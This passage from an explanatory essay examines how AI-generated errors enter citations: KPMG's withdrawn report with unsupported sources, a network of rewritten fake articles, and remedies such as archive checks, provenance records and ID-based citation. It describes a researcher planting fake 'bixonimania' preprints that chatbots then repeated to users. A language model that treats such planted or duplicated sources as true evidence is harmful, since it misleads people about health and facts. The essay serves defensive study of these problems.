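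Some of the failures were easy to see once somebody opened the source. KPMG's report cited a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway company was using AI agents, but the release doesn't mention AI. In another source, about the Dutch telecoms company KPN, the word "agents" refers to people.

GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, so outside confirmation is important. Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI* says the *Financial Times* verified the inaccuracies and contacted some of the companies KPMG had described. The Swiss bank UBS called the report's account of its AI agents "factually incorrect", and Swiss Federal Railways said the claims about its own were "not accurate". These replies are stronger evidence than any citation check, because a company should know what software it runs. The support check had already flagged both cases, since neither source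 described AI agents.

It is less certain that a language model caused the errors. The citations repeatedly name the subject of an article as its author, a mistake a person would be unlikely to make so consistently. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* gives the example of a blog post about London's transport authority that KPMG credited to the authority. But AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the AI system and the extent of its use as unconfirmed. KPMG told reporters that it takes the accuracy of its publications seriously, had removed the report and was reviewing how it came to publish it. It added that it expects staff to validate content and verify sources when they use AI.

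By then, the report had been online for more than seven months. Three trade publications and a large Czech newspaper had covered it, and GPTZero shows conversations in which ChatGPT and Gemini cite it. KPMG had also published nearly identical versions for different countries, so a search could return several apparent sources with the same content. A citation to any of these pages would have passed an existence check and probably a support check.

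One claim that spread was that 55 percent of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. GPTZero points out that another KPMG report from the same month gives 71 percent. Both figures could be right, because the second counts executives who consider AI "a top investment priority", which is a weaker claim. Readers can't check this because the first report cites only "KPMG research" for its figure. Removing the report may make checking harder, because the articles that repeat the figure are still online but their source is gone.

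KPMG isn't the only large firm with this problem. According to City AM, EY withdrew a study of loyalty programmes in May after similar findings, and Deloitte gave the Australian government a partial refund for a report with errors caused by AI. All three firms would probably be on a list of reputable publishers.

### Fake articles that exist

An existence check also can't catch a fake work that someone has posted. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes how Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, looked at who had cited her on Google Scholar. One publication appeared to be a rewrite of a preprint she had written with two colleagues. It listed six authors, none of whom existed, and gave three of them the same affiliations as O'Brien and her colleagues.

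A reference to this article would pass an existence check. It might also pass a support check, and its claims might be true, since they came from real research. But a reader, or a program that counts sources, could treat the original and the rewritten copy as two studies with the same result. Schuster and colleagues found that models favoured a claim after seeing the same text twice. A reworded copy would be harder for a program to recognise as a repeat.

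*Fake Diseases and Fake Papers* (Reuther, 2026) summarises a *Nature* report about a researcher at the University of Gothenburg who invented an eye condition called "bixonimania" and posted two fake preprints about it to see what would happen. Within weeks, major chatbots were telling people that they had the condition, and peer-reviewed articles later cited the preprints. The summary gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how often planted papers have this effect.

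The preprints contained obvious jokes, including thanks to Starfleet Academy from *Star Trek*. Anyone who read them for a few minutes would probably have noticed. A program that only matched titles, or compared one claim with one passage, could easily have missed the jokes. A serious attempt to deceive wouldn't include them, and a fact-checker would then find little evidence to check the claims against, because medical journals don't publish articles about diseases that nobody has.

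### What the remedies cost and what they miss

The easiest check is to look for an old copy of the page, which is free and takes about a minute. If the Internet Archive saved the page before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a chatbot is very unlikely to have written it. The date the Archive saved the page is also better evidence than the date printed on it, which is easy to change. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* uses the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, to separate dead links from links that a model invented. However, the Archive doesn't save every page, so a missing copy doesn't prove that a link was never real.

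An archive date doesn't help with recent claims, which are often the ones people want to check. A reader who refused to trust anything written after 2022 would have no evidence about a new drug. Old text can also be wrong, and citations to the nonexistent paper, which has 43 of them, may have begun before ChatGPT was released.

A provenance record, which states who or what wrote a text and where its content came from, would help with newer material. According to Naddaf and Quill, most publishers already require a simple version by making authors disclose their use of AI, although the rules on what to disclose vary. Disclosure takes an author a few minutes, but it depends on the author's honesty and memory. In Cabanac's case, for example, a co-author of the dental paper said they had independently reviewed the references ChatGPT suggested, yet the corrupted one still got in.

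Software could create the record automatically, but someone could lose it by copying the text into a new document. A record of who wrote a text also doesn't show whether the text is true. It would mainly help show whether two sources are independent. If two health websites both disclosed that the same model wrote their pages on velotrine, a reader would know not to count them as two independent sources.

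Developers can also restrict a system to a curated collection, such as a database of scholarly works. Tay describes a design that makes it almost impossible for such a system to invent a reference. Each passage in the database has an ID, and the model cites a passage by writing only its ID. Ordinary software then checks that the search returned a passage with that ID and replaces the ID with the stored reference. The model never writes a title or an author's name, so it can't make one up. Tay cites a 2023 thesis that found no fabricated references from early academic search tools such as Elicit and Scopus AI.

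Somebody has to build and maintain the collection, and the system can't use anything outside it. This is a serious limitation for news, and for law and the social sciences, where databases have large gaps. The method also doesn't stop a model from misdescribing a passage it cites correctly. And a collection can contain bad works, because a paper written entirely by a language model can still have a DOI and be indexed.

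Tracing a claim to its first appearance is the most thorough remedy and usually the slowest. A reader who saw the 55 percent figure in a newspaper could follow it to KPMG's report, which attributes it to "KPMG research", but could trace it no further. Other claims lead only to a vague citation or a deleted page. If each of the report's 45 citations took ten minutes to trace, one person would need seven and a half hours, which would cost $450 at $60 an hour. That is a small expense for KPMG before publication, but few readers would spend that long on a free report.

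People who check a source can save others from repeating the work if they publish what they find where people and programs will see it. The paid version of ChatGPT recognised the nonexistent education paper when it found a post that exposed it. Naddaf and Quill describe a neuroscientist, Michał Wójcik, who samples references with his own software and checks the suspicious ones by hand. He has used PubPeer, a website where researchers comment on published work, to report more than 500 papers with broken or mismatched DOIs. Readers who look up one of those papers there can see the problem in seconds, but they get no warning if they see only the paper or another article that cites it.
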